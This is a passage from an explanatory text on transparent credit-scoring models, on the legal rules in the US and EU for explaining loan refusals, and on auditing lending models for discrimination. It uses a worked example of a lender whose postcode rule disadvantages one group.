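Everyone the lender now approves would score at least 55, and everyone it refuses would score at most 45, so the scorecard reproduces all eight decisions. It also shows the postcode penalty. The applicant in the example refusal could see their score of 45 and work out which changes would bring it to 50.

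This is the formula that LIME produced with equal weights. It was 5 points wrong for everyone as an explanation, but that error disappears if the formula replaces the black box, because 45 would then be the applicant's score. If only the decisions matter, a simpler scorecard works: 2 points for high income, 1 for a long history, −1 for a flagged postcode, and approval for a total of 2 or more.

The 25-point scorecard matches the lender's formula at the current cutoff but not at every other cutoff. If the lender raised its cutoff to 70, the formula would still approve the 125 people with high income, a long history and a flagged postcode, but the scorecard would give them 65 points and refuse them.

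### Optimal rule lists and sparse trees

Most tree learners choose one question at a time and never reconsider it, so they can end up with a larger or less accurate tree than necessary. Newer algorithms compare complete models instead. CORELS, which builds ordered rule lists, minimises

share of training records misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by more than one percentage point to be worth adding. Suppose the example lender trains CORELS on its own past decisions. Refusing everyone costs 0.375. The single rule "if income is high, approve", with refusal for everyone else, costs 0.125 + 0.01 = 0.135. A list with two rules makes no errors and costs only 0.02:

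1. If income is low, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the history is short and the postcode is flagged, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve. (This default doesn't count as a rule.)

CORELS would return this list for any λ below 0.125. Unlike a learner that adds one question at a time, it can't get stuck on the high-income rule.

Checking every possible list would take too long, so CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. On the Broward County data that ProPublica used to study COMPAS, CORELS found the best list in under a minute. The list's three rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18–20, for people aged 21–23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences. Rudin reports that the list's true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses 137 questions.

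The same approach works for trees. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, says that current programs find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. CART, a tree learner from 1984, splits and prunes by rules of thumb, so a good small tree may exist even when CART has poor accuracy in a comparison.

### Additive models

Points and rules divide a feature such as age into a few steps. An additive model can give each feature a whole curve:

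log-odds of default = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

Anyone can plot the curves, and a prediction is just the sum of one reading from each. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe how it learns:

1. Fit a very small tree, using only the first feature, to the errors that remain.
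2. Add a small fraction of that tree's output to the model and update the errors.
3. Do the same for each of the other features in turn, then start again, for up to ten thousand rounds.
4. Add together all the trees for each feature to get its curve.

Because the steps are small, the order of the features hardly matters.

A sum of single-feature curves cannot represent interactions, so developers often add functions of two features, which a reader can view as contour maps. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, predicted bicycle rentals from 17,379 records. Adding these two-feature functions to an EBM reduced its typical error (root mean square) from 99.8 rentals to 49.4.

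Pair terms also make the model harder to check. In an EBM trained on LendingClub loans, Schwartz and colleagues found a pair term that raised the predicted risk for people with high incomes and small loans, which makes no financial sense. The term only corrects the sum of the separate curves for income and loan size, so the total may still be reasonable, but a reader has to combine three functions to check this. Adding nine pairs improved the model's performance by at most 0.4%, so this lender could have left them out. Koike's alternative restricts each pair to a single smooth hump or dip. With 15 of these, the error on the bicycle data was 66.0, so the simpler shapes lost part of the gain from using pairs.

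The example lender's secret formula is an additive model with one pairwise term, a bonus for combining high income with a long history, so it would be readable if the lender published it. According to Rudin, the documentation for COMPAS suggests that it too would be readable if Northpointe published it.

### Rudin's argument

Besides criticizing post hoc explanations, Rudin argues that complicated models are easier to use wrongly. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 75% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. Judges also need to know what a score already includes to tell how much to adjust it for other information they have. According to Rudin, COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this.

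Cynthia Rudin's most important claim is that black boxes usually add little accuracy when the features are already meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

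Rudin explains this by noting that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect.

1. Outcomes such as default are partly random, so two people with identical records may turn out differently.
2. This noise makes it impossible to single out one best model, and leaves a large set of models with nearly the same accuracy.
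3. If simple models can closely approximate complicated ones, a large enough set will contain some simple models.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which the third step can be proved. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within distance δ. If four non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the set, it contains at least four simple models, one in each ball.

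The argument shows only that accurate simple models are likely to exist. It fails if simple models approximate complicated ones badly or if there is little noise. Rudin accepts the second exception and gives image recognition as an example, since a picture of a chair always shows a chair. "Simple" also covers a wide range of models. Rudin's examples include additive models and optimised trees, which, unlike a logistic regression on age, can represent a risk that falls with age and then levels off. Alcarva's comparison of a neural network with a logistic regression is therefore weak evidence of what a good transparent model would lose.

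### Objections other than accuracy

Companies that charge for each prediction could lose their income if they published a three-rule list. Rudin sees policy as the only solution. One of her proposals would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate transparent models are on the same task. She also suggests replacing licence fees with a lump sum paid to developers and releasing the model to the public.

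Firms also argue that secrecy prevents people from gaming the model. Rudin replies that if a score measures the right things, people can raise it only by becoming better borrowers. The example lender's model doesn't meet this condition because it uses postcode, and moving house doesn't make anyone more likely to repay. But her reply doesn't cover applicants who lie. If the lender publishes an income threshold, they will know what income to claim, so the lender would have to verify incomes.

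The computing time needed to develop a transparent model is a weaker objection than it used to be. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found that methods designed to produce small models take significantly longer to train. But in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), tuning took an average of 21 seconds for an EBM and about two minutes for RuleFit, which builds a weighted list of rules. XGBoost, a widely used tree ensemble, took eight seconds. These differences are negligible for a lender. The larger cost is paying analysts who understand both lending and these methods, and many firms don't employ any.

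A transparent model may still use features whose values can't be explained. In Schwartz and colleagues' EBM, the second most important feature was the applicant's FICO score, which another company calculates with a secret formula. A reader can see exactly how the EBM uses the score but not how the score was calculated.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) argues that Rudin's choice no longer exists in many fields, because nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes using the language model to extract facts from documents and a readable network of probabilities to reason from them. This makes the reasoning checkable, but Leonelli concedes that translating text into the network's variables is the least certain part of the design. A lender whose records are already in tables can avoid this problem.

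### What the comparisons show

Older comparisons in credit gave mixed results. In a 2015 benchmark of 41 classifiers, ensembles gained 0.03–0.05 in AUC. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. She reports no difference in performance between transparent and black-box models on those data.

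More recent results on credit support her. Schwartz and colleagues trained three models on LendingClub loans issued up to July 2015 and tested them on loans from August 2015 to December 2018. The AUC was 0.674 for the EBM, 0.669 for XGBoost and 0.665 for logistic regression. An EBM using only ten of the 87 features did almost as well. They did not tune the models extensively, so XGBoost might have overtaken the EBM with more tuning. Still, all three scores are close, which fits the argument about noise.

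The 2026 comparison that measured tuning times covers 24 real datasets, some on credit risk, and tunes every model. It also counts the parts a reviewer would have to inspect, such as the leaves of a tree or the entries in an EBM's tables.

| Model | Type | Average AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Tree ensemble | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| EBM | Additive model with pairs | 0.908 | 2,278 |
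| XGBoost | Tree ensemble | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Weighted rules | 0.900 | 133 |

The EBM was almost as accurate as XGBoost but had more parts. It is easier to read than the count suggests, because neighbouring entries form a curve that people can understand at a glance. But a model small enough to inspect part by part lost nearly 0.01 in AUC, and 133 rules and terms are already a lot to read.

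In other experiments, using a transparent model reduced performance more. Selbæk and Hammer found an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an additive model, and they consider this a real loss. They argue that a black box with explanations can be the better choice, because predictions rebuilt from the explanations were, on average, nearly as good as the black box's own.

The strongest evidence of a gap comes from TabArena, a benchmark that adds new methods as they appear. *TabAbax* (2026) gives its standings for November 2026 on 38 classification datasets. TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating based on how often one method beats another, with a default random forest set at 1,000. For each method, it also reports how much lower the best method's error is, averaged over the datasets, as *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) explains.

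| Method | Elo | How much lower the best error is |
|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2, a foundation model | 1,929 | 4% |
| XGBoost | 1,365 | 20% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 22% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 32% |

By the usual Elo formula, XGBoost would beat the EBM on about 59% of datasets, and LimiX-2 would on about 97%. A foundation model for tables is a neural network trained in advance on many other tables. The last three rows are for combinations of several tuned models, which are harder to understand than a single model. A single tuned EBM has a rating of 1,268.

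These results weaken part of Rudin's case. In 2025, she wrote that complex neural networks had made no noticeable progress on many noisy problems. They now lead this benchmark by a wide margin, so comparing a transparent model only with tree ensembles such as XGBoost is no longer enough to show how much performance it gives up. But the benchmark averages results over many kinds of data, so it does not show how much a foundation model would improve predictions on loan data, where noise may leave little room for improvement.

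No single type of transparent model is a safe default. Billa and colleagues compared seven types on 79 classification datasets and found no stable ranking. Dataset characteristics such as size or class imbalance did not reliably predict which type would do best.

### A procedure for choosing

A lender therefore has to measure the trade-off on its own records, and should start with the transparent model.

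1. Fit several transparent models, including a scorecard, an optimised tree or rule list, and an additive model with and without pairs. Check that people can interpret each feature as well as the model.
2. Train several black boxes on the same records, including a tree ensemble and a current foundation model, and tune both sides with equal care.
3. Test all of them on later loans that played no part in training, and report the range of uncertainty for the difference. If very different algorithms score about the same, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests taking this as a sign that an equally accurate simple model may exist.
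4. Examine the cases that only the black box gets right. They may reveal a missing feature or interaction that the developer can add to the transparent model.
5. Convert the remaining gain into correct decisions and money, then compare it with the cost of what nobody will be able to check.

Suppose the black box gets five more decisions right per 1,000 applicants than a transparent model, and each mistake costs the lender £400 on average. The lender gains £2,000 per 1,000 applicants, which has to cover the cost of producing and testing explanations and the harm from errors those tests miss. The lender should not make this comparison alone, because it keeps the £2,000 while applicants bear much of the harm. Rudin's weaker proposal would at least let a regulator see the figures.

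At a cutoff of 50, the example lender's secret formula and the scorecard make the same decision about all 1,000 applicants, so the lender would lose no accuracy by publishing the scorecard. At a cutoff of 70, they would disagree about 125 applicants, and the lender would need those applicants' repayment records to find out which model was right.

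## Giving a refused applicant reasons

A lender has to give a refused applicant reasons, whether it decides with a scorecard or a black box. US law requires a short statement of the main reasons, and EU law gives people a right to an explanation of an automated decision. Both let the lender choose how to work out the reasons, so different methods can produce letters that give different reasons for the same refusal and all look lawful.

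### Adverse action notices in the US

In the US, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice, which states the principal reasons for the refusal. This duty also covers some unfavourable changes to existing credit. It comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the notice is meant to discourage discrimination, because lenders know they will have to explain themselves, and to let applicants see where they fell short, so they can improve or correct an error.

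The official interpretation of Regulation B adds four points.

- The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- A lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that it scored, and may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.
- The lender may choose its own method of selecting the reasons. One example method names the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people at or slightly above the passing score. Another uses the average of all applicants.

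In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. In 2025, it withdrew its circulars on the subject along with other guidance, but the Act, the notice requirement and the official interpretation still apply. A lender therefore cannot excuse inaccurate reasons by citing its model's complexity. An April 2026 rule changed how Regulation B deals with discrimination but left the notice requirement in place.

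### Turning attributions into principal reasons

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to produce these notices from Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Shanklin and colleagues examined the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would recognise. Several measures of credit history might become one factor.
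2. Choose an approved profile as the reference.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors.
4. Name the factors that contributed most to the refusal.

The law gives some guidance on the second step. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant instead of approving them, which favours comparing the applicant with someone who was approved. The first official example uses people who only just passed as the comparison, and an applicant who wants to qualify needs to know how they fell short of the cutoff, not of an ideal borrower. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the reference should be close to the cutoff. The bank's procedure allows this, but its illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

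For the example refusal, this choice determines which reason comes first.

| Reference | History | Postcode | Notice with one reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just approved: high income, short history, unflagged postcode (50 points) | 0 | −10 | Postcode |
| 75th percentile: high income, long history, unflagged postcode (80 points) | −30 | −10 | Credit history |
| All applicants (45 points on average) | −12.5 | −5 | Credit history |

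The reference with the most legal support produces the reason the applicant can do least about. It also gives credit history no weight, although a long history would have been enough to get the loan. A lender can avoid this by comparing the applicant with more than one approved profile. Compared with an approved applicant who also has a flagged postcode (70 points), the refused applicant falls short only on history, so the two comparisons together produce both reasons.

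The law gives less guidance on how to divide an effect among features that act together. Shanklin and colleagues describe a model in which a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the combined factors, so a notice that gives two reasons would list missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

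Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite weakness. It misses effects that require two changes, such as the example lender's bonus for combining high income with a long history. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between the two rankings. A lender could calculate both and examine any factor that ranks near the top of only one.

### The EU right to an explanation

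The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. When it allows such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, that person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The words "right to an explanation" appear only in the preamble, so lawyers disagreed for years about whether the right existed.

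The Court of Justice settled that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too low. When she asked for an explanation, the bureau sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

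An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that CK should receive the formula, her data, the value assigned to each factor and the ranges of data that led to the same value. To let her check all this, the expert wanted the bureau to add a list of scores that it had calculated by the same rule over a year. The Court of Justice took a different approach:

- The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used.
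- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it.
- A national court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different result.

The last point allows counterfactual explanations, but the first limits how a lender can use them. If the example lender's letters gave only true counterfactuals that left out postcode, applicants could not tell that the lender had used their postcode. The letters would therefore probably be inadequate in the EU.

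The ruling does less to help a person check whether an explanation is true. CK has a separate right to see her data and check that they are correct. But if a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was therefore invalid. A person who suspects that an explanation is false may have to rely on a regulator or court to check it. CK had good reason to be suspicious, because the score the bureau sent her did not fit the refusal.

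### The SCHUFA judgments

The firm that calculates a score is often not the one that refuses the applicant. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, holds data on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). Banks used to refer refused customers to SCHUFA, which replied that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in whether someone gets a contract. Customers then had to show that the score had played that role, usually without knowing what happened inside the bank.

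On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four such cases. SCHUFA had already sent each claimant a table of the scores it had passed on in the previous 12 months, with a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history. *SCHUFA-Auskunft* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that the claimants also wanted to know how SCHUFA had arrived at the scores. A court in Dresden had largely agreed with them.

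SCHUFA won all four appeals, and the cases return to the court in Dresden. However, the written reasons are less favourable to SCHUFA than the result, according to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026). If a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against each other. It cannot refuse simply by calling its method a trade secret. The Dresden court must now check whether each score was decisive, and the claimants must reword two requests that the top court found too vague. The top court also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves.

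The judgments make it easier to prove that a score was decisive. The lawyer Beata Hubrig (2026) explains in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that if a company refuses a contract soon after receiving a score, courts will now presume that the score caused the refusal. She welcomes this but objects that people have no right to the deeper explanation until a score has harmed them. Her objection is strongest when a file contains a mistake, because the person can already ask for a copy of the data but may not learn how much the mistake matters until a landlord or bank has turned them down. A ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, published by gesetzefinden.at (2026), also makes the right depend on an automated decision, which can include a score that is decisive for another company's decision.

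The four cases concern letters from 2023 and an older scoring model. Since spring 2026, SCHUFA has been replacing that model with a score based on 12 criteria, which it presents as more transparent. In June, the consumer federation reported complaints that the new score was still hard to follow.

### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, considers Article 18(8) its central provision for credit scoring. If a lender assesses creditworthiness through automated processing of personal data, this article gives the consumer a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment from the lender. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

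Article 18(3) also limits which reasons a lender can have, because the assessment must rest on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. The example lender would have to show that a flagged postcode is information of this kind, which would be difficult. Germany adopted its own rule on scoring, in force from the same day. A draft from early 2026 would have banned the use of address data without exception, and the industry association Bitkom (2026) singled out that ban in its comments. A lender in Germany should check what the final text allows before giving postcode any weight.

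Under Article 86 of the AI Act, when a firm bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this article. The European Commission has since proposed delaying many of the rules for high-risk systems, so lenders may need to check the current timetable.

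Górski argues that Article 86 doesn't apply to credit scoring, because it covers only cases in which EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, and the Consumer Credit Directive does. But the exception applies only "to the extent that" another law provides the right, so Article 86 may still apply where no other law does. For example, it could cover a sole trader who is refused a business loan, if a member of staff made the final decision after seeing a score. The Directive protects only consumers, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply if the staff member did more than approve the score's result.

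### Writing the letter

A lender that wants one procedure for both legal systems could follow these steps:

1. Save the exact record, model version, score and cutoff used for the decision. An explanation from a later version may describe a different model.
2. Compare the applicant with approved people near the cutoff, and list every smallest change that would have reversed the refusal.
3. Turn the features into reasons that an applicant can recognise, without hiding one feature inside a vague category.
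4. Name all the principal reasons, including any that the applicant cannot change.
5. State the details used, so that the applicant can check them.
6. State how different details would have changed the result, and run each change through the model before sending the letter.
7. Explain how to correct an error, ask for a review by a person and contest the decision.

US law doesn't require the fifth and sixth steps in this form, but both support the notice's purpose of helping people correct errors and improve. The three letters below, written for the example refusal, show how much these two steps add.

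**Letter 1.** "We are unable to offer you a loan. The principal reason is the length of your credit history."

**Letter 2.** "We cannot offer you a loan. The principal reasons are the length of your credit history and the area where you live."

**Letter 3.** "We cannot offer you a loan. Our automated system gave your application 40 points, and we lend at 50 or more. It used three details: your high income, your short credit history and your postcode, which is on our flagged list. You would have scored 70 with a long credit history or 50 with an unflagged postcode, and either score would have been enough. If any of these details is wrong, you can send us proof and we will score your application again. You can also ask a member of staff to review the decision and consider your objections."

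| Can the applicant... | Letter 1 | Letter 2 | Letter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the refusal? | Only in part, because postcode is missing | Knows both reasons but not how they combine | Yes |
| Correct an error? | Only in the credit history | In history or postcode, after asking what the lender recorded | In any of the three details |
| Contest the decision? | Has little to argue with | Can object to the use of postcode | Can object to postcode and ask for a review |
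| Act to get a loan? | Yes, by building a history | Yes, but may think that both must change | Yes, and knows that one change is enough |

Letter 1 is the riskiest. A US lender could defend it by comparing the applicant with all applicants and giving only the top reason. But if the applicant is compared with someone who just passed, postcode is the only reason for the refusal, so the letter omits a principal reason and gives a different one. In the EU, the applicant could not tell from the letter that the lender had used postcode.

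Letter 2 would probably be acceptable in the US, where the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, but it can still mislead. A reader who thinks that both history and postcode have to change would expect refusals for all three people who differ from the applicant in one feature. The reader would be right about only one of them, which is no better than guessing without a letter. The word "either" in letter 3 prevents this mistake.

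Letter 3 comes closest to what the Court of Justice described, but for a consumer loan in the EU it would need two additions. The first is an explanation of the risks of automated processing, which the Consumer Credit Directive requires, for example that an out-of-date record can lower the score. The second is a reason for flagging the postcode.

### How legal experts reacted

Current explanation methods don't produce anything like letter 3 on their own. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed the methods' raw output to specialists in data protection law. The researchers trained a random forest on credit data from southern Germany, with 81.5% accuracy, and explained two of its refusals, one correct and one mistaken. Each expert took the role of a bank's internal legal adviser and saw a global SHAP chart and two of three local explanations: SHAP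 values, alternatives from DiCE, and a pair of rules from LORE.

The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their views on legal compliance were mixed, so the researchers could not say any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Whether an explanation seemed compliant depended closely on whether it would help a person use their rights. The experts gave similar answers for the correct refusal and the incorrect one.

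The study is too small to rank the methods. Of about 30 experts contacted, nine completed the questionnaire and six gave interviews, and only four people assessed LORE. It also predates the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, which might have changed some of the experts' views on alternatives like DiCE's. The criticisms are still useful to a lender, because the bank customers who would receive these explanations know less about the law than the experts and have less reason to study a chart.

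### Reasons are not evidence of a mistake

An applicant may understand a refusal perfectly and still have no way to show that it was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, contrast contesting a decision with recourse. Recourse takes the refusal as correct, while someone who contests it believes that the lender made a mistake. The paper compares two decisions:

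correct decision, given the features = approve if P(repays | true features) > τ

actual decision = approve if estimated P(repays | recorded features) > τ

Here P is a probability, and τ is the lowest chance of repayment that the lender accepts. The actual decision can be wrong because the model estimates the probability badly or because the record is wrong. Even the correct decision can misjudge a person, since some people with a low chance of repayment would repay.

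Freiesleben and colleagues use these definitions to distinguish four levels of error, from the strongest ground for overturning a refusal to the weakest.

| What is wrong | What could show it |
|---|---|
| This applicant would have repaid | Important evidence that the model ignored |
| This applicant's true features justify approval | An error in the record, or equally good models that disagree |
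| The model makes a wrong decision about someone similar | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with common sense |
| The model's estimate is off for someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with common sense |

Counterfactuals, anchors and LIME reach only the lower two levels. Letter 3 shows why, because the applicant learns from it only that someone with the same income and history but an unflagged postcode would get a loan. If postcode is irrelevant to repayment, the lender is wrong about one of the two people, but the letter doesn't show which. Suppose, as before, that people with a long history repay and nobody else does. Both people have a short history, so the lender is wrong to approve the other person and was right to refuse the applicant.

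Three kinds of evidence give stronger grounds:

- **An error in the record.** If the applicant actually has a long credit history, the correct score is 70, and the lender should approve the loan by its own rules.
- **Evidence that the model ignored.** The applicant might have repaid several loans abroad that don't appear in the lender's file.
- **Equally good models that disagree.** If the lender could have used another model with the same support from data and theory, and that model would have approved the applicant, the refusal depended on an arbitrary choice.

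Applicants can find the first kind if they get a copy of their data, and they may already have the second. They can rarely find the third, because only the lender has the data and the other models. A reviewer at the lender could check for the third kind before confirming a refusal.

Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately hold lenders to their own standards, because most disputes end in negotiation and never reach a court. This makes the evidence hard for a lender to dismiss, but it doesn't address the complaint an applicant may have that nobody should lose a loan because of their postcode, however well it predicts repayment. Counterfactuals are more useful for that complaint, because letter 3 is proof that postcode made the difference.

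Huang and Grote offer a qualified defence of counterfactual explanations. They are easy to produce without access to the model's internals, and easy to understand, since children learn to reason about what might have been between the ages of five and twelve. Huang and Grote define contestability as giving people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, and they accept that a single counterfactual often provides too little. In particular, it is a poor way to find errors in data or computation.

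The proposed remedy of letting applicants test a few changes of their own would help them find errors in the lender's records. Suppose the lender has wrongly recorded an applicant's postcode as flagged. A letter stating only that a long credit history would have been enough gives no hint of the error. If the applicant can enter their true details, the model approves them. With one query, and without seeing the file, the applicant has learned that the lender's record must be different.

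*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) proposes a similar right to test decisions and lists five ways a challenge can fail. People may get no explanation, no evidence to check it against, nowhere to appeal, no standard for judging the appeal, or no correction if they win. Explanation methods address only the first. Letter 3 would help with the second and offers a review, but the lender could still conduct it without a clear standard.

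Stewart also examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions in areas such as credit, housing and employment. Among those with an outcome, people without access to evidence won one of 11 (9%), and people with full or partial access won 101 of 109 (93%). Stewart warns that the gap is almost certainly due in part to which cases reach court. The coding probably widens the gap too, because Stewart counted a borderline case as having partial access if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim, and such claims are more likely to win. The figures therefore do not show how many more refused applicants would succeed if lenders gave them evidence.

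### Explanation and justification

Górski objects to answering a legal question with a technical explanation. An applicant might learn that being 55 contributed 40% to a refusal, or that the lender would have approved someone aged 50. Neither statement establishes that the lender was entitled to count age that way. He warns that technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction", in which firms comply formally and consumers learn nothing useful.

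Górski argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification, grounded in the rules that govern the decision. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is the reasons that support it. Judges give supporting reasons when they write a judgment, whatever first led them to their view.

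For the example refusal, this would require the lender to defend its use of postcode by stating why it flagged the area, what evidence links the flag to repayment, and how the flag counts as financial or economic information under the Consumer Credit Directive. If it couldn't, the refusal would be open to challenge even though letter 3 describes the calculation perfectly. Huang and Grote use "justification" more broadly, to refer to whether a firm should be using a model at all. They would leave that question to experts and place the burden of proof on the firm, since an applicant cannot be expected to test a model's reliability.

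However, a justification written separately from the model may be reasonable but untrue. The lender could write that a short credit history makes repayment hard to predict. But it approves people with the same income and history if their postcode is unflagged, so the short history cannot explain the refusal by itself. In the EU, the lender must explain the principles it "actually applied", and in the US it must describe the factors it actually scored. It should therefore work out the true reasons first and then justify each of them. If it cannot justify one, it should change the model, because the model would still use that reason even if the letter omitted it.

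## Testing a lending model for discrimination

The applicant in the example refusal can learn from letter 3 that an unflagged postcode would have been enough for a loan. The letter does not show that, among people with the same three details, the lender refused 100 in group B but only 25 in group A. An auditor has to compare the decisions of many applicants to find such a pattern, and can then use explanation methods to find which features cause the difference. The auditor then asks whether the lender can justify using those features and whether another model would work as well with a smaller gap.

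### Defining the groups

The auditor first chooses which characteristics to test and which groups to compare within each. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and the receipt of public assistance, among other characteristics. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) compared non-Hispanic white applicants with a combined group of black and Hispanic applicants, and left out Asian applicants. Combining groups gives larger samples but can hide differences between them.

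Outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask applicants about their race, so auditors have to estimate it. Blattner and colleagues used a common method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines two clues:

P(group | surname, address) is proportional to P(group | surname) × P(address | group)

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B. If one of them lives in a flagged postcode, the chance that this person is in group B rises to (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 86%. In an unflagged postcode, it falls to 27%.

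Mistakes in these estimates can make the approval gap look smaller or larger than it is. The example lender's true gap is 15 points. If an auditor guesses each applicant's group from their surname and is right for a random 80% of each group, the measured gap is only 9 points, because each guessed group includes people from the other group. Guessing from postcodes instead is also right for 80% of each group, but the measured gap is 25 points, because the lender also uses postcodes in its decisions.

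Auditors can use the probabilities as weights instead of assigning each person to one group. Someone with a 20% chance of being in group A counts as a fifth of a person in A and four-fifths of a person in B. With postcodes, this gives approval rates of exactly 45% and 30%, because postcode is the only link between group and decision in the example. Adding surnames, as BISG does, would not change that result. With surnames alone, weighting shrinks the estimated gap further, to about 5 points. Weighting is therefore reliable only if the clues include whatever connects group to the decision, and an auditor of a real lender can't know in advance whether they do. Auditors can check the method by trying it on mortgage records, where lenders do collect race.

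### Comparing outcomes

The approval gap is the difference between two groups' approval rates, here 45% − 30% = 15 points. Auditors also divide the lower rate by the higher one, which gives 30/45 = 0.67. US lenders call this the adverse impact ratio and often compare it with a benchmark of four-fifths, or 0.8. The benchmark comes from 1978 federal hiring guidelines and isn't a legal limit in lending, but a ratio below it usually leads to closer examination.

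The two measures can give different impressions of the same model. If the example lender lowered its cutoff, the gap would stay the same while the ratio rose.

| Cutoff | Approved in A | Approved in B | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 30% | 15 | 0.67 |
| 40 | 70% | 55% | 15 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 95% | 80% | 15 | 0.84 |

At a cutoff of 30, the lender would pass the four-fifths test even though it refused 20% of group B and only 5% of group A. An auditor should therefore compare the groups' refusal rates as well as their approval rates.

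A third measure, the standardised mean difference, uses scores and so doesn't depend on the cutoff. It is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of all scores. The example lender's averages are 48 and 42 and the standard deviation is 19.4, so the result is 0.31. This measure can show a difference that approval rates miss at some cutoffs. At a cutoff of 70, the lender would approve 25% of each group, even though their average scores differ.

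Auditors may also compare approval rates among only the applicants who would repay, which gives the equal-opportunity difference. Suppose again that people with a long history repay and nobody else does. The lender approves half of the people with a long history in each group, so this difference is zero. The whole approval gap then comes from people who would default, of whom the lender approves 40% in group A and 10% in group B. The lender could cite the zero difference in its defence, but it still accepts bad risks more readily in group A, and the postcode rule that causes this doesn't help it find good borrowers.

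Real lenders rarely know whether the people they refuse would have repaid. In the data that Blattner and colleagues used to train their models, 45% of records had no repayment outcome, mainly because the applications had been rejected. The researchers also found that different measures of disparity ranked the same models in different orders, so auditors should choose their main measure in advance, as with measures of faithfulness.

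### Calculating the uncertainty

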